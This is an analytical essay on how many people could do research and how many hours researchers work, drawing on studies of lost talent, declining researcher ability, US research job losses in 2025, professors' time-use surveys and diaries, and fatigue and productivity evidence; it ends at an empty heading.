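Many people who could do research never get the chance. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, the economists Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. Children with parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Among children in New York City, differences in mathematics scores at about the age of eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in patenting between richer and poorer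 children. Many poorer children with high scores never patented anything, and the economists call them "lost Einsteins".

Some of the remaining gap could reflect talents or interests that early test scores miss. But the economists also found that children were more likely to patent in a particular technology if they grew up among people who invented in it. Inherited ability cannot easily explain why a child who grows up near computer engineers later patents in computing rather than in medical devices, so contact with inventors probably matters in its own right.

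Bell and colleagues calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. This is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that all these groups are equally able and interested, and that employers would have jobs for everyone. What happened to American mathematicians after 1992 shows why the number of jobs matters.

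Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, found a similar loss between countries. They followed 2,272 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point on the 42-point scale was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life. Yet contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

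Some of these contestants no doubt used their talent in other careers, so the loss to mathematics is larger than the loss to society. But students in poor countries usually get less coaching, so the same score may indicate more talent, and the comparison may understate what mathematics loses. The contestants' careers show that mathematics loses some exceptional people, but because the group is tiny, they don't show how good the next several million researchers would be.

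### Whether expansion lowers average ability

An expansion of research may recruit quite different people from those these studies identify. In the United States, the number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Productivity in the economy grew no faster than before, so growth per researcher fell steeply. Many economists think this is because new ideas are getting harder to find. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that much of the decline occurred because the average researcher became less able.

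Nobody has a direct measure of research ability for the years since 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They define researchers as graduates in scientific, engineering or related occupations who report R&D as their main activity. The survey that records this began in 1993, so for earlier years they multiply the census count of graduates in each occupation by the share who are researchers, adjusted for trends.

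Their model gives each person an ability for research, an ability for other graduate work, and a general ability that determines how much they gain from college. People go to college if they expect the gain to exceed the cost. Graduates choose research if its pay and other rewards are better for them than those of other work. The distribution of ability in the population stays the same over time, so when college expands, the new graduates must have less general ability than earlier ones. Some of these new graduates become researchers.

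The size of the decline depends on how far the newcomers fall below earlier graduates. Ekerdt and Wu choose the distribution of ability that best reproduces several facts about pay, most importantly that the pay of researchers and other graduates has become much more unequal since 1960. In the model, inequality rises because the new graduates extend the range of ability downwards. Ekerdt and Wu also use data on job changes, in which researchers who left for other work earned about 8% less than those who stayed. This suggests that researchers close to leaving are somewhat less able than average.

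On these assumptions, the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. A revised estimate by Ekerdt and Wu (2026) puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth of college education. College graduates rose from about 10% to 37% of the workforce, while the share of graduates who worked as researchers fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

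The abstract of the latest version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* attributes about half of the measured fall in research productivity to this change in ability. The 2024 figures give a similar share, about 45%, if the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year and their average ability fell by 1.2% a year. But a sixfold increase over 57 years amounts to about 3.2% a year, and at that rate the fall in ability would explain only a little over a third of the decline in productivity.

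This part of the decline should end once researchers stop increasing as a share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu therefore forecast faster long-run growth than models that treat the whole decline as permanent. In a standard model with population growing at 1% a year, their correction raises long-run growth in income per person from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that selection caused all of the increase in pay inequality among graduates. New technology, changes in taxes or very high pay at a few firms could also have raised inequality. In the 2026 version, if selection caused only 90% of the increase, the estimated fall in ability would be about 47% instead of 52.6%. Ekerdt and Wu also note that other forces may have reduced inequality, in which case the fall would be larger than they estimated.

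Other evidence points in the same direction. The 2026 version compares two groups of Americans whom government surveys followed from 1979 and from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied aptitude test scores, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the later inventors may have had less experience, or needed longer to learn what was already known, so the patents do not prove that ability fell. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2020) found that the average IQ of people starting a PhD in Denmark dropped substantially after a 2002 reform expanded doctoral training.

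If the estimates are right, researchers' share of the American labour force rose 2.3-fold while their average ability halved, so research labour per worker, adjusted for ability, grew by only about a fifth. A world with Denmark's density of researchers might therefore gain much less than the sixfold increase in their numbers suggests.

However, the loss depends on where the new researchers come from. Ekerdt and Wu find that researchers' average ability fell because more people went to college, and that graduates' career choices slightly raised it. The 8% pay gap suggests that employers could recruit more existing graduates into research without lowering the average much. Graduates who moved into research from other work were already earning about 20% more than those who stayed. A country that recruits researchers from its engineers and programmers could therefore do better than one that relies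 on sending more people to college.

The model also excludes lost Einsteins because it assumes that everyone faces the same cost of going to college, so only ability decides who goes. In reality, parents' money and neighbourhood also matter. An expansion that removes such barriers could recruit people who are more able than some current researchers, whereas just adding college places may have the effect that Ekerdt and Wu describe.

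### Research jobs and visas in the United States, 2025–2026

Recent events in the United States allow a rough test of whether people or funded posts are scarcer now. *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (Gresser, 2026) gives the following figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gresser works for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and strongly criticises the Trump administration's science policy.

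| December | Research jobs | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 788,000 | |
| 2021 | 860,000 | +72,000 |
| 2022 | 913,000 | +53,000 |
| 2023 | 934,000 | +21,000 |
| 2024 | 941,000 | +7,000 |
| 2025 | 921,000 | −20,000 |

Gresser's count of working scientists appears to be a count of jobs at private firms and institutes that specialise in research. If so, it includes office staff but leaves out federal scientists, most university researchers and engineers in manufacturing.

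During 2025 the administration cut the staff of the Centers for Disease Control by a third and that of NASA by a fifth. It also cancelled $2.6 billion of awards from the National Institutes of Health and $1.6 billion from the National Science Foundation. For 2026 it proposed to cut federal R&D support by 22%, from $197.5 billion to $154 billion. By late January 2026, Congress had restored most of the money for several science agencies, and a scientific association expected an overall cut of 3.6%. But Congress had not finished the bills for the defence and health departments, which provide about 77% of federal R&D funding.

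Government cuts cannot explain the whole change in research jobs, because growth had already slowed to 7,000 jobs in 2024. A fall in private investment may also have contributed. Worldwide venture capital fell from $694 billion in 2021 to $354 billion in 2024, according to *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World*, a report by NCSES, the American government's statistical centre for science. Firms in the United States received 60% of the 2024 total, and many young biotechnology and software companies depend on venture capital.

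A shortage of people is a much less likely cause. The 9% fall in foreign enrolment in science and engineering came too late to explain the losses, because most of the missing students would not have looked for research jobs until 2026 or later. Master's enrolment fell by 24%. If master's students were at least three eighths of foreign students in these fields, that drop accounts for the entire fall, and doctoral enrolment may not have declined at all. In 2025 there seem to have been fewer funded posts than people to fill them, at least across research as a whole. Figures on pay and unfilled vacancies would be a better test, and might show shortages in particular fields.

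People could become the scarcer factor later. In January 2026 the administration stopped processing immigrant visas, which allow permanent settlement, for people from 75 countries. Students normally enter on temporary visas, so the decision does not directly prevent them from coming, but it may discourage those who hope to stay. Foreign students on temporary visas earn about 17,000 American doctorates in science and engineering a year, and about 11,000 of these graduates are still in the country ten years later. If the United States lost two full years of such students, it would eventually have about 23,000 fewer scientists and engineers with doctorates, slightly more than the number of research jobs it lost in 2025. Most of that shortage would appear only in the 2030s, because a doctorate takes five years or more.

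## How many hours researchers work, from surveys and diaries

American professors estimate that they work about 50 hours a week, and on average they spend well under half of that on research. Nearly all the detailed evidence on researchers' time comes from American universities. It leaves out most of the world's researchers, including the many engineers who do research in firms, so it is a better guide to how professors divide their week than to how long a typical researcher works.

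### The length of the week

The best survey of total hours dates from 2003, when the National Science Foundation approached about 40,000 US residents with American doctorates in science, engineering or health. The 80% who replied reported how many hours they worked in a typical week at their main job. Hoffer and Grigorian (2005), in *All in a Week's Work*, averaged the answers of everyone who worked at least 35 hours.

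| Full-time doctorate holders, 2003 | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Government | 45.2 |
| Industry, non-profit bodies and self-employment | 47.6 |
| Universities and colleges | 50.7 |
| of whom: on the tenure track, not yet tenured | 52.5 |
| of whom: tenured | 51.1 |
| of whom: postdoctoral researchers | 50.3 |
| of whom: not on the tenure track | 48.7 |

Academics on the tenure track, who are still trying to earn a permanent appointment, worked the longest weeks, but only 16% longer than government scientists. Other differences were also small. Biologists and agricultural scientists averaged 50.5 hours a week and psychologists 46.6, and hours had no clear link to years since the doctorate. Women without children at home worked as long as men without them, while mothers worked about two hours a week less than fathers. All these figures exclude second jobs, which 13% of full-time respondents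 had in 2001.

The average had hardly changed two decades later. For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors at about 150 of the most research-intensive American universities between October 2022 and March 2023. The 4,357 who took part expected to work an average of 49.1 hours a week over the next five years. Myers and colleagues asked about this period to get the hours of a normal week rather than those of an unusual term. These forecasts may leave out extra work that the professors didn't see coming.

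Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and colleagues invited completed the survey. Respondents' publication and grant records were within a few per cent of the average for everyone invited, which suggests they were typical in research output. This is weaker evidence that their hours were typical, since the busiest professors may have ignored the invitation and nobody has records of how long the non-respondents work. Myers and colleagues could check honesty about pay by comparing reported salaries with public ones, but no such check exists for hours.

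Surveys that ask for more detail tend to give higher estimates of the working week. A 1999 survey of American faculty added up the hours they reported for four kinds of work and got 53.3, compared with 50.7 from the single question in 2003. Hoffer and Grigorian think the difference in method may explain part of the gap. At Iowa State University, where faculty tracked their hours in different weeks of the autumn term of 2018, tenured and tenure-track staff averaged 54.8 hours, according to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019). The average for all faculty there was 53.9 hours, down from 58 in 2012.

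### How the week divides

The professors in the Myers survey expected to spend 37% of their time on research, 27% on teaching, 16% on administration, 9% on raising funds, 4% on patients and 7% on other work. At 49 hours a week, that comes to about 18 hours of research.

At medical schools, time spent on research depends heavily on the job. The Association of American Medical Colleges surveyed 20,123 faculty at 29 institutions between 2015 and 2018. In its *Allocation and Perceptions of Effort* (2019), full-time faculty in the basic sciences, such as biochemistry, spent 32 to 35 hours a week on research. Clinical faculty worked about as many hours in total, but spent 27 to 28 of them on patients and only 10 to 12 on research. In both groups, women worked two or three hours a week less than men. Among the basic scientists, most of that difference was in research.

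Professors at universities that stress teaching have about as little research time as the clinicians. The anthropologist John Ziker studied his colleagues at Boise State University, where policy sets aside 60% of working time for teaching by default. *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* describes his method, a type of diary that anthropologists often use. Student assistants interviewed 30 faculty members about everything they had done the day before, from four in the morning until four the next morning. *Time Distribution of Faculty Workload at Boise State University* reports that the interviews took place over two weeks in April 2013 and covered 166 days.

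The 30 participants' diaries showed an average working week of 61 hours. Research took 17% of working time on weekdays and 27% at weekends, or about 11 hours a week, and nearly a quarter of those research hours fell on Saturday or Sunday. Even 11 hours may overstate the time spent on research itself. Only 3% of weekday work was what Ziker classed as primary research, and 2% was writing manuscripts, which together make less than three hours from Monday to Friday. The rest of the research time went on activities such as reading, meetings, email and conferences. Across all their duties, participants spent 17% of weekday working time in meetings and 13% on email.

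| Group | Total hours | Research | Teaching | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical schools, basic science (AAMC) | 54–56 | 32–35 | 11 | 9–10 |
| Iowa State, tenured or tenure-track | 55 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Research-intensive universities (Myers and colleagues) | 49 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Medical schools, clinical (AAMC) | 54–57 | 10–12 | 9 | 35–37 |
| Boise State diaries (Ziker) | 61 | 11 | 25 | 25 |

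The categories do not match exactly, because Iowa State counts supervising students' research as teaching, while Myers and colleagues count it as research. But no change of definition could explain a threefold difference in research hours between groups whose total hours differ by at most a quarter. Research time depends much more on what an employer wants from its staff than on how long they can work. Moving hours from patients to research would not always be worthwhile, since a surgeon with 30 free hours would not necessarily make a good biochemist.

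Administrative work rises sharply after tenure. In data from Myers and colleagues, increases in teaching, administration and other work account for about 80% of the fall in research and fundraising time over the ten years after tenure. The data compare people at different career stages in a single survey, which is weaker evidence than following the same people over time. They still suggest that universities give increasing amounts of other work to people they have just selected for their research.

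### Grant applications and paperwork

Professors spend between four and seven hours a week raising money. The average for the whole Myers survey is four hours. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) uses a subsample of 2,640 professors from the same survey, who expected to spend seven hours a week on fundraising and 20 on research, and to obtain about $130,000 a year in grants. That is roughly $400 for each hour of fundraising. This may be a good use of an individual professor's time, but more applications do not increase a funding agency's budget.

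*To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), a survey that included 113 astronomers, found that lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal and co-investigators spent 55 hours each. People who spent more hours on a proposal were no more likely to win the grant. If one proposal in five succeeds, as at the National Institutes of Health in 2006, lead investigators spend 580 hours on proposals for each grant won. With one co-investigator per proposal, the total is 855 hours, about half a working year. Some of this time is useful, because planning an experiment is part of doing it, and scientists sometimes carry out ideas from failed proposals.

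Scientists who win a grant also have to administer it. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, through which American federal agencies and research institutions try to reduce paperwork, has measured how much time this takes. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analysed usable answers from 13,453 principal investigators, the scientists in charge of federally funded projects, or about 26% of those invited. The investigators estimated that only 58% of their research time on these projects went on research itself.

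| Use of research time on federal projects | Share |
|---|---|
| Research itself, including reading and writing papers | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award, such as purchasing, budgets and staff | 13.6% |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award, such as approvals and protocols | 5.7% |

The remaining 42% is a share of the time spent on federal projects, not of the whole working week. These investigators spent about half their working time on research, and federal projects made up 73% of that. In a 50-hour week, they would spend about 18 hours on federal projects, including seven to eight hours on requirements. More than a third of that time goes to writing proposals. Schneider and colleagues accept that proposals and reports may contribute something to the research.

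The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) also puts the loss at more than 40% of federally funded research time. Slides of the same title about that report (Nichols, Pritt and Helman, 2025) give 44% and leave out the words "federally funded", so a reader might apply the figure to all research.

There is little evidence that this heavy burden grew between the partnership's first two surveys. In 2005 the partnership invited 23,325 investigators, and the 6,081 who took part also put the burden at 42% (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). Schneider and colleagues had expected an increase by 2012 because the government had added regulations. Either investigators found ways to absorb the new rules, or people answer such questions from a general impression that changes slowly. The share of all working time spent on research did fall, from 58% to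 50%, but the wording of that question had changed.

In a 2025 survey of about 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, only 45% agreed that they had enough time for research. People can feel short of time because they have fewer hours or because they have more to do in them, so this result doesn't show that researchers' hours have fallen.

### Why people overstate very long weeks

Most of these figures depend on people's estimates of their own hours, and the longest estimates are the least reliable. In *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (2011), the sociologist John Robinson and colleagues compared American workers' estimates with their diaries. People who claimed to work 75 hours a week or more overestimated by about 25 hours on average.

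Some people who report very long weeks may be boasting or remembering a bad week as a typical one. But very long estimates would be too high on average even if people were honest and equally likely to guess too high or too low. Few people work 75 hours a week and many work 60 or 65, so most people who report 75 hours work somewhat less and guessed too high.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose professors' true weeks follow a bell curve with an average of 49 hours and a standard deviation of 10 (about two thirds of them work between 39 and 59 hours). Suppose their guesses are off by a random error with a standard deviation of 9 hours. The reported hours then have a standard deviation of

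√(10² + 9²) ≈ 13.5 hours,

which is what Myers and colleagues found. The best estimate of the true week of someone who reports 75 hours is the average plus a fraction of the excess:

49 + (10² ÷ (10² + 9²)) × (75 − 49) ≈ 63 hours.

Someone who reports working 80 hours a week overstates by 12 hours on average, while someone who reports 35 probably works about 41. These figures assume a particular split between real differences in hours and reporting error, but any random error tends to make high reports too high and low reports too low. Stories of 80-hour weeks in laboratories therefore deserve more doubt than the average of 50, in which errors in both directions cancel.

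At Boise State, by contrast, a survey gave shorter hours than the diaries did. In the initial survey, 9% of faculty reported working 40 hours or less, 40% reported 41 to 50 and 35% reported 51 to 60, according to The Cavalier Daily (2014), a student newspaper. These answers imply an average of a little over 50 hours, about ten fewer than in the diaries. Ziker's 30 volunteers may have been unusually busy, and April is close to the end of the teaching year. The diaries also included professional travel, receptions and short spells of email in the evening, which people may not think of when they estimate their working week. Ziker warns that his sample is not random, so the 61-hour figure is weak evidence about professors in general, and the diaries are more useful for showing how professors spend their working time.

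### Download records

Digital records don't depend on memory, but they measure online activity rather than hours worked. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring Scientists' Working Timetable*, recorded more than 1.8 million downloads of papers and book chapters from the publisher Springer on weekdays and weekends in April 2012. Springer's website showed the city of each download, which they used to convert the times to local time. In the United States, Germany and China, downloads between 8 in the morning and 11 at night were more than 60% as frequent at weekends as on weekdays. Many scientists clearly work at weekends. This is roughly consistent with Ziker's diaries, in which his colleagues worked about half as long on a weekend day as on a weekday.

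The download records are weaker evidence about work at night. Just after one in the morning on weekdays, American downloads ran at more than half their average rate for the whole day, and German ones at about a fifth. Wang and colleagues conclude that working overnight is particularly common among American scientists, but it seems unlikely that half as many Americans are doing research at that hour as at an average moment of the day. Students writing essays, people abroad who connect through American servers and programs that download papers in bulk could all raise the figure. Wang and colleagues left out one set of Chinese data because downloads from Tianjin had jumped to hundreds of times their usual level, a jump that looks automated.

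Later studies found that the download pattern varies by country and website. In *Exploring Scientists' Working Timetable* (2013), a follow-up with more countries, Canadian downloads dropped steeply after 5 p.m., while American ones continued late into the night. *Scientists are Working Overtime and at the Weekends* (2021) compares Springer with Sci-Hub, a website that offers pirated papers. Springer's downloads fell steeply from Saturday to Sunday, but the Sci-Hub data did not support the idea that scientists take the weekend off. Publishers' records may understate weekend work, because scientists at home may find Sci-Hub easier to use than their university's subscriptions.

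None of these records can measure how many hours anyone works in a week. A download takes a few seconds and could be part of ten minutes of work or ten hours, and a researcher running an experiment or doing mathematics on paper may download nothing all day.

### The world's research hours

The number of researchers and the length of a standard working year give a rough estimate of all the hours that people spend on research. UNESCO counted 8.8 million FTE researchers for 2018. A conventional year of 1,750 hours is 40 hours a week for nearly 44 weeks, so

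8.8 million × 1,750 hours ≈ 15 billion hours a year.

The 12 million researchers of 2023 would work 21 billion hours a year. With the shorter year of 1,600 hours that the OECD's rules imply, the two totals would be 14 billion and 19 billion hours.

These totals already exclude the time researchers spend teaching and sitting on committees, because they are based on FTE figures. A lecturer who spends 30% of working time on research adds only 525 hours to the total. Multiplying by 30% again would leave 158 hours and subtract the same teaching time twice. That reduction would be correct only if the total were based on a headcount.

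People who manage research projects count as researchers, so statisticians probably count much of the time spent on project budgets and progress reports as research. Some of the 15 billion hours are therefore spent on administration. We cannot use the American figure of 42% to estimate how many, because it applies to professors with federal grants, and many researchers work in firms that never apply for one.

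Counting overtime would raise the estimate, because FTE figures leave it out. In 2003, American scientists with doctorates worked between 45 hours a week in government and 51 in universities. If researchers everywhere did the same, and spent the usual share of the extra hours on research, the total for 2018 would be 17 to 20 billion hours. That is probably too high, because these scientists worked full time in a country with long hours.

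About 1.8 million copies of a program, running nonstop all year, would match the 15 billion hours that researchers worked in 2018, and 2.4 million would match the hours worked in 2023. This assumes that each copy could do every part of research and achieve as much in an hour as a person. Matching the number of hours is therefore not very demanding for automation, and how much gets done in those hours matters more.

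### Hours lost to rest and to other duties

A professor's week also shows how much time reform could and could not return to research. With eight hours of sleep a night, the average professor in the Myers survey divides the 168 hours of a week as follows.

| Use of the week | Hours |
|---|---|
| Research | 18 |
| Teaching, administration, fundraising and other work | 31 |
| Sleep | 56 |
| Meals, family, rest and everything else | 63 |

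Only sleep and part of the last row are biological limits. A professor with no other duties could do 49 hours of research in the same working week, 2.7 times as many as now. A program running day and night would work 3.4 times as many hours as that professor. In this comparison, rest and private life account for somewhat more of the program's advantage than teaching and administration do. People could give up some private time, but tired researchers would probably achieve less in each extra hour.

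Reform could not return all of the 31 hours to research, because someone has to teach, partly to train new researchers. If one professor stops teaching, another must teach more or the university must hire someone. Fundraising and administration, which take about 12 hours a week, are better candidates for cuts. Halving them would raise research time by a third if all the saved hours went to research.

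Investigators themselves expect smaller savings. In the 2012 survey, they thought good administrative help would save them four or five hours a week. They also thought it would cut the time they spent on requirements by about 27%, but that is only about two of the seven or eight hours calculated above. Not all of the saved time would go to research. When federal agencies relaxed some grant rules in the 1990s, more than 2,500 faculty members reported that 90% of the time they saved went to scholarly work, and 73% of that to research itself. About two thirds of the saved time therefore went to research. At that rate, administrative help would add between one and three and a half hours of research to the professor's 18.

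Even this modest gain has been hard to get. Experts have proposed simpler rules every few years for decades, but agencies have adopted few of them, according to *Simplify Research Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology. Part of the reason is that many of the rules have a purpose. In the 2012 survey, the rules that most often took substantial time were those protecting animals and human volunteers. These rules apply no matter who designs the experiment, so automated scientists who worked with animals or patients would need the same approvals, although they might fill in the forms faster.

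## What an extra hour of work yields

Tired people get less done in an hour, but the best measurements of how much less come from factories and call centres. No experiment seems to have assigned researchers to longer or shorter weeks and compared what they discovered.

Studies of working time distinguish average output per hour, which is total output divided by hours worked, from marginal output, which is what one more hour adds. The value of working longer depends on marginal output, which can be far below the average in a long week because the early hours keep the average high even when the last hour adds almost nothing.

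### Munition workers and call-centre staff

During the First World War, many British munition workers worked more than 60 hours a week, and the government set up a committee to find out whether such hours were worthwhile. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed figures that one of the committee's investigators had collected in a large factory, mostly in 1916. The figures include 122 weekly observations of four groups, about 210 workers in all, whose average week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Hours changed mainly because of holidays, illness, material shortages and the army's demand for shells, so they depended less on each worker's keenness than hours in most jobs do.

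Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week.

These results are enough to reconstruct the curve approximately. If marginal output falls in a straight line from its normal level at 49 hours to zero at 63, a week of H hours (for H above 49) produces as much as

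H − (H − 49)² ÷ 28

normal hours.

| Hours worked | Output, in normal hours | Average output per hour | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 54 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 63 | 56 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 70 | 54 | 0.78 | −0.50 |

Going from 49 to 63 hours a week therefore adds only seven hours' worth of output for 14 more hours of work. Losing the weekly day of rest reduced output by about another 10%. Pencavel estimates that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days.

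The turning points are less certain than the general shape. Pencavel chose 49 hours as the break partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, although other break points fitted the data less well. In simpler curves without a break, output peaks at 64 or 67 hours. Few observations lie beyond that point, and Pencavel's more cautious reading is that output hardly responds to hours above 60. The figures also leave out workers who were at home sick, some perhaps because of long hours, so they may understate the damage from long hours. Some of the damage may also come later. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, apparently found that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one.

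That last result comes from the summary in Collewet and Sauermann (2017), *Working Hours and Productivity*, a study of 332 people who answered calls for a Dutch mobile phone company between 2008 and 2010. A planning department set their daily hours based on expected calls, so again people are unlikely to have worked longer on days when they felt energetic. When an agent spent 1% more time on calls in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. At that rate, output per hour is about 7% lower on an eight-hour day than on a four-hour day.

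Even this small loss may overstate the effect of fatigue. Customers were slightly less likely to call again after speaking to agents who had worked longer, so the agents may have slowed down partly to give better answers. And when Collewet and Sauermann counted all time at the workplace, including breaks, the loss disappeared. This measure suits researchers better, because their estimates of their hours presumably include breaks too. However, most of the agents worked part-time, so the study can't show what happens in a 60-hour week.

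Research could tire people sooner than either job, because it requires more thought. It could also reward long hours more, because the fifth hour can yield more than the first. A mathematician may need an hour to get back into a difficult proof, and a biologist may have to stay until an experiment ends.

### The claim that people can think hard for only four hours a day

Many writers on productivity put the limit much lower for demanding mental work. Burkeman, in *The three-or-four-hours rule for getting creative work done*, thinks almost nobody can consistently do more than three or four hours of seriously focused work a day. Cook (2013), in *Four hours of concentration*, quotes the author Cal Newport, who calls about four hours of intense practice "the cognitive limit".

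Part of the support comes from the lives of famous people. Nautilus' *Darwin Was a Slacker and You Should Be Too* (2017) describes Charles Darwin working three 90-minute periods a day and the mathematician Henri Poincaré thinking hardest from ten to noon and from five to seven. The mathematician G. H. Hardy told a friend that four hours of creative work a day was about the limit. These examples show that people can achieve great things while working short hours, but not that longer hours would have added nothing. A writer looking for a pattern can also leave out people who don't fit it. A reader of the blog post *Epistemic spot check* points out that the economist Herbert Simon wrote that he worked 60 to 80 hours a week, though Simon did not say how much of that was hard thinking.

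The other support is a study of violinists. *Epistemic spot check* traces the claim from Newport's book *Deep Work* to a 1993 article by the psychologists Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, and then to the older experiments it cites. Several of these tested memory for digits or reaction times, one with only three people. In the most relevant experiment, soldiers who trained in telegraphy for four hours a day learned as much as those who trained for seven. But the four-hour group spent another four hours a day learning other things. The experiment therefore suggests a limit on how much of one skill people can absorb in a day, not on how long they can use their minds.

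Ericsson and his colleagues studied 30 violin students in West Berlin. Teachers had picked out ten as possible international soloists and ten as good violinists, and the other ten were training to be music teachers. All of them kept diaries for a week. The two stronger groups practised alone for an average of 3.5 hours a day, weekends included, in sessions of about 80 minutes, while the future teachers practised for 1.3 hours. The students chose these hours themselves, and the researchers did not have anyone practise for six hours to test whether the last two helped. Across all three groups, the students spent about 51 hours a week on music, including lessons, rehearsals and performances, which is close to an American professor's working week.

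The study is best known, however, for concluding that differences in practice largely explain differences in skill. Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland (*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, 2019). This time the interviewers did not know which group each student was in, and the students did not know that there were groups.

| Practice alone, by students' own estimates | Hours per week | Total hours by age 18 |
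|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 22.7 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 30.7 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 9.6 | 4,558 |

In the replication, the best violinists practised less per week than the good ones, and accumulated practice explained 26% of the differences in skill, compared with 48% in the original study. The replication did not test the four-hour limit, but the good violinists averaged 4.4 hours a day over a seven-day week, and one of them reported 45.5 hours a week, or 6.5 a day. Some of this is exaggeration, since students in both studies estimated more practice than they later recorded in their diaries.

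Even a firm limit on violin practice would be weak evidence about how long scientists can work. Musicians practise to improve a skill, listening for every mistake and repeating difficult passages, and too much practice can injure them. A day of research usually includes reading, writing, calculation, conversation and waiting for equipment, and a scientist who is too tired for one of these can often still do another. The four-hour limit may be roughly right for the hardest part of the work, as Hardy thought, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

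### Sleep loss and mental fatigue

Researchers can also gain hours by sleeping less, and good experiments have tested how this affects performance. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory, randomly assigning some to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks and keeping others awake for three nights in a row. By the end of the two weeks, people allowed six hours or less did as badly on some tests of attention and memory as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep. Their performance kept falling, but they hardly noticed because they stopped feeling sleepier after the first few days.

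Sleep loss harms some tasks much more than others. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined the results of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Lapses in simple attention increased by 0.78 standard deviations, so the average sleepless person did worse than about 78% of rested people. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. A scientist short of sleep may therefore be more likely to misread an instrument than to draw a wrong conclusion from it. But laboratory reasoning tests are short and have known answers, so they may not measure how tiredness affects choosing a problem or noticing something odd.

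Researchers have found it harder to show that long mental work harms people who sleep normally. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists had people multiply numbers in their heads for up to 12 hours a day on consecutive days. Ericsson and his colleagues, who believed in a daily limit, conceded that such experiments had largely failed to show a decline in performance. But discomfort increased so much that nobody could be expected to continue for more than about four days. If this is typical, people usually stop because the work becomes unbearable, while they are still able to do it. Discomfort would still limit research, but motivation, variety and breaks could shift the limit.

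### Working hours and publications

According to Nautilus, the psychologists Raymond Van Zelst and Willard Kerr asked their colleagues at the Illinois Institute of Technology in the early 1950s how long they spent at the workplace, and compared the answers with the number of articles each had published. Those who spent 10 to 20 hours a week there had published the most articles. Output fell to half that level at 35 hours, rose again at 50, and was lowest above 60.

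These hours were spent at the workplace, and much of that time may have gone to teaching or administration. The most productive scientists may have done their research at home. In responses to a separate question, output was highest among people who worked at home for three to three and a half hours a day. Nautilus adds the two peaks together to get 25 to 38 hours a week, or four to six hours a day. This assumes that the same people were at both peaks. It also appears to count five days of work at home but divide the total by six. Dividing by five gives five to seven and a half hours a day, which is close to an ordinary working day.

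A deeper problem with comparing scientists is that those who work longer also differ in other ways. Suppose keen scientists work 10% longer than their colleagues and, because they are also more able, publish 20% more per hour. They will publish 32% more papers (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32), and anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute the whole difference to the extra hours. Such comparisons can also underestimate the value of extra hours, if scientists stay late to rescue projects that are going badly. A natural experiment that changed the same scientists' hours would avoid both errors.

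### The pandemic

COVID-19 reduced scientists' working hours. In April 2020, Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 senior scientists in the United States and Europe for *Unequal Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020). The average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Both figures are well above the 49 hours in their later survey of American professors, perhaps because busier people answered or because they exaggerated. Research time fell most for scientists who needed laboratories and for parents of young children. With other differences held constant, it fell about 17% more for scientists with a child under six than for those without.

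The follow-up, *Potentially Long-Lasting Effects of the Pandemic on Scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021), found that research time had largely recovered by January 2021. But scientists who did no work on COVID-19 started about 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Many probably used the lockdowns to write up results they already had. If so, their publications would drop only years later.

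The pandemic reduced the hours researchers worked, but it also changed what each hour could produce, because it closed laboratories, stopped conferences and separated colleagues. New projects may depend more on chance conversations than on time at a desk. Dividing the missing projects by the missing hours therefore doesn't give the yield of an hour. The pandemic is better evidence that childcare and access to equipment limit research time, and institutions can do something about both.

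### How long a researcher can usefully work

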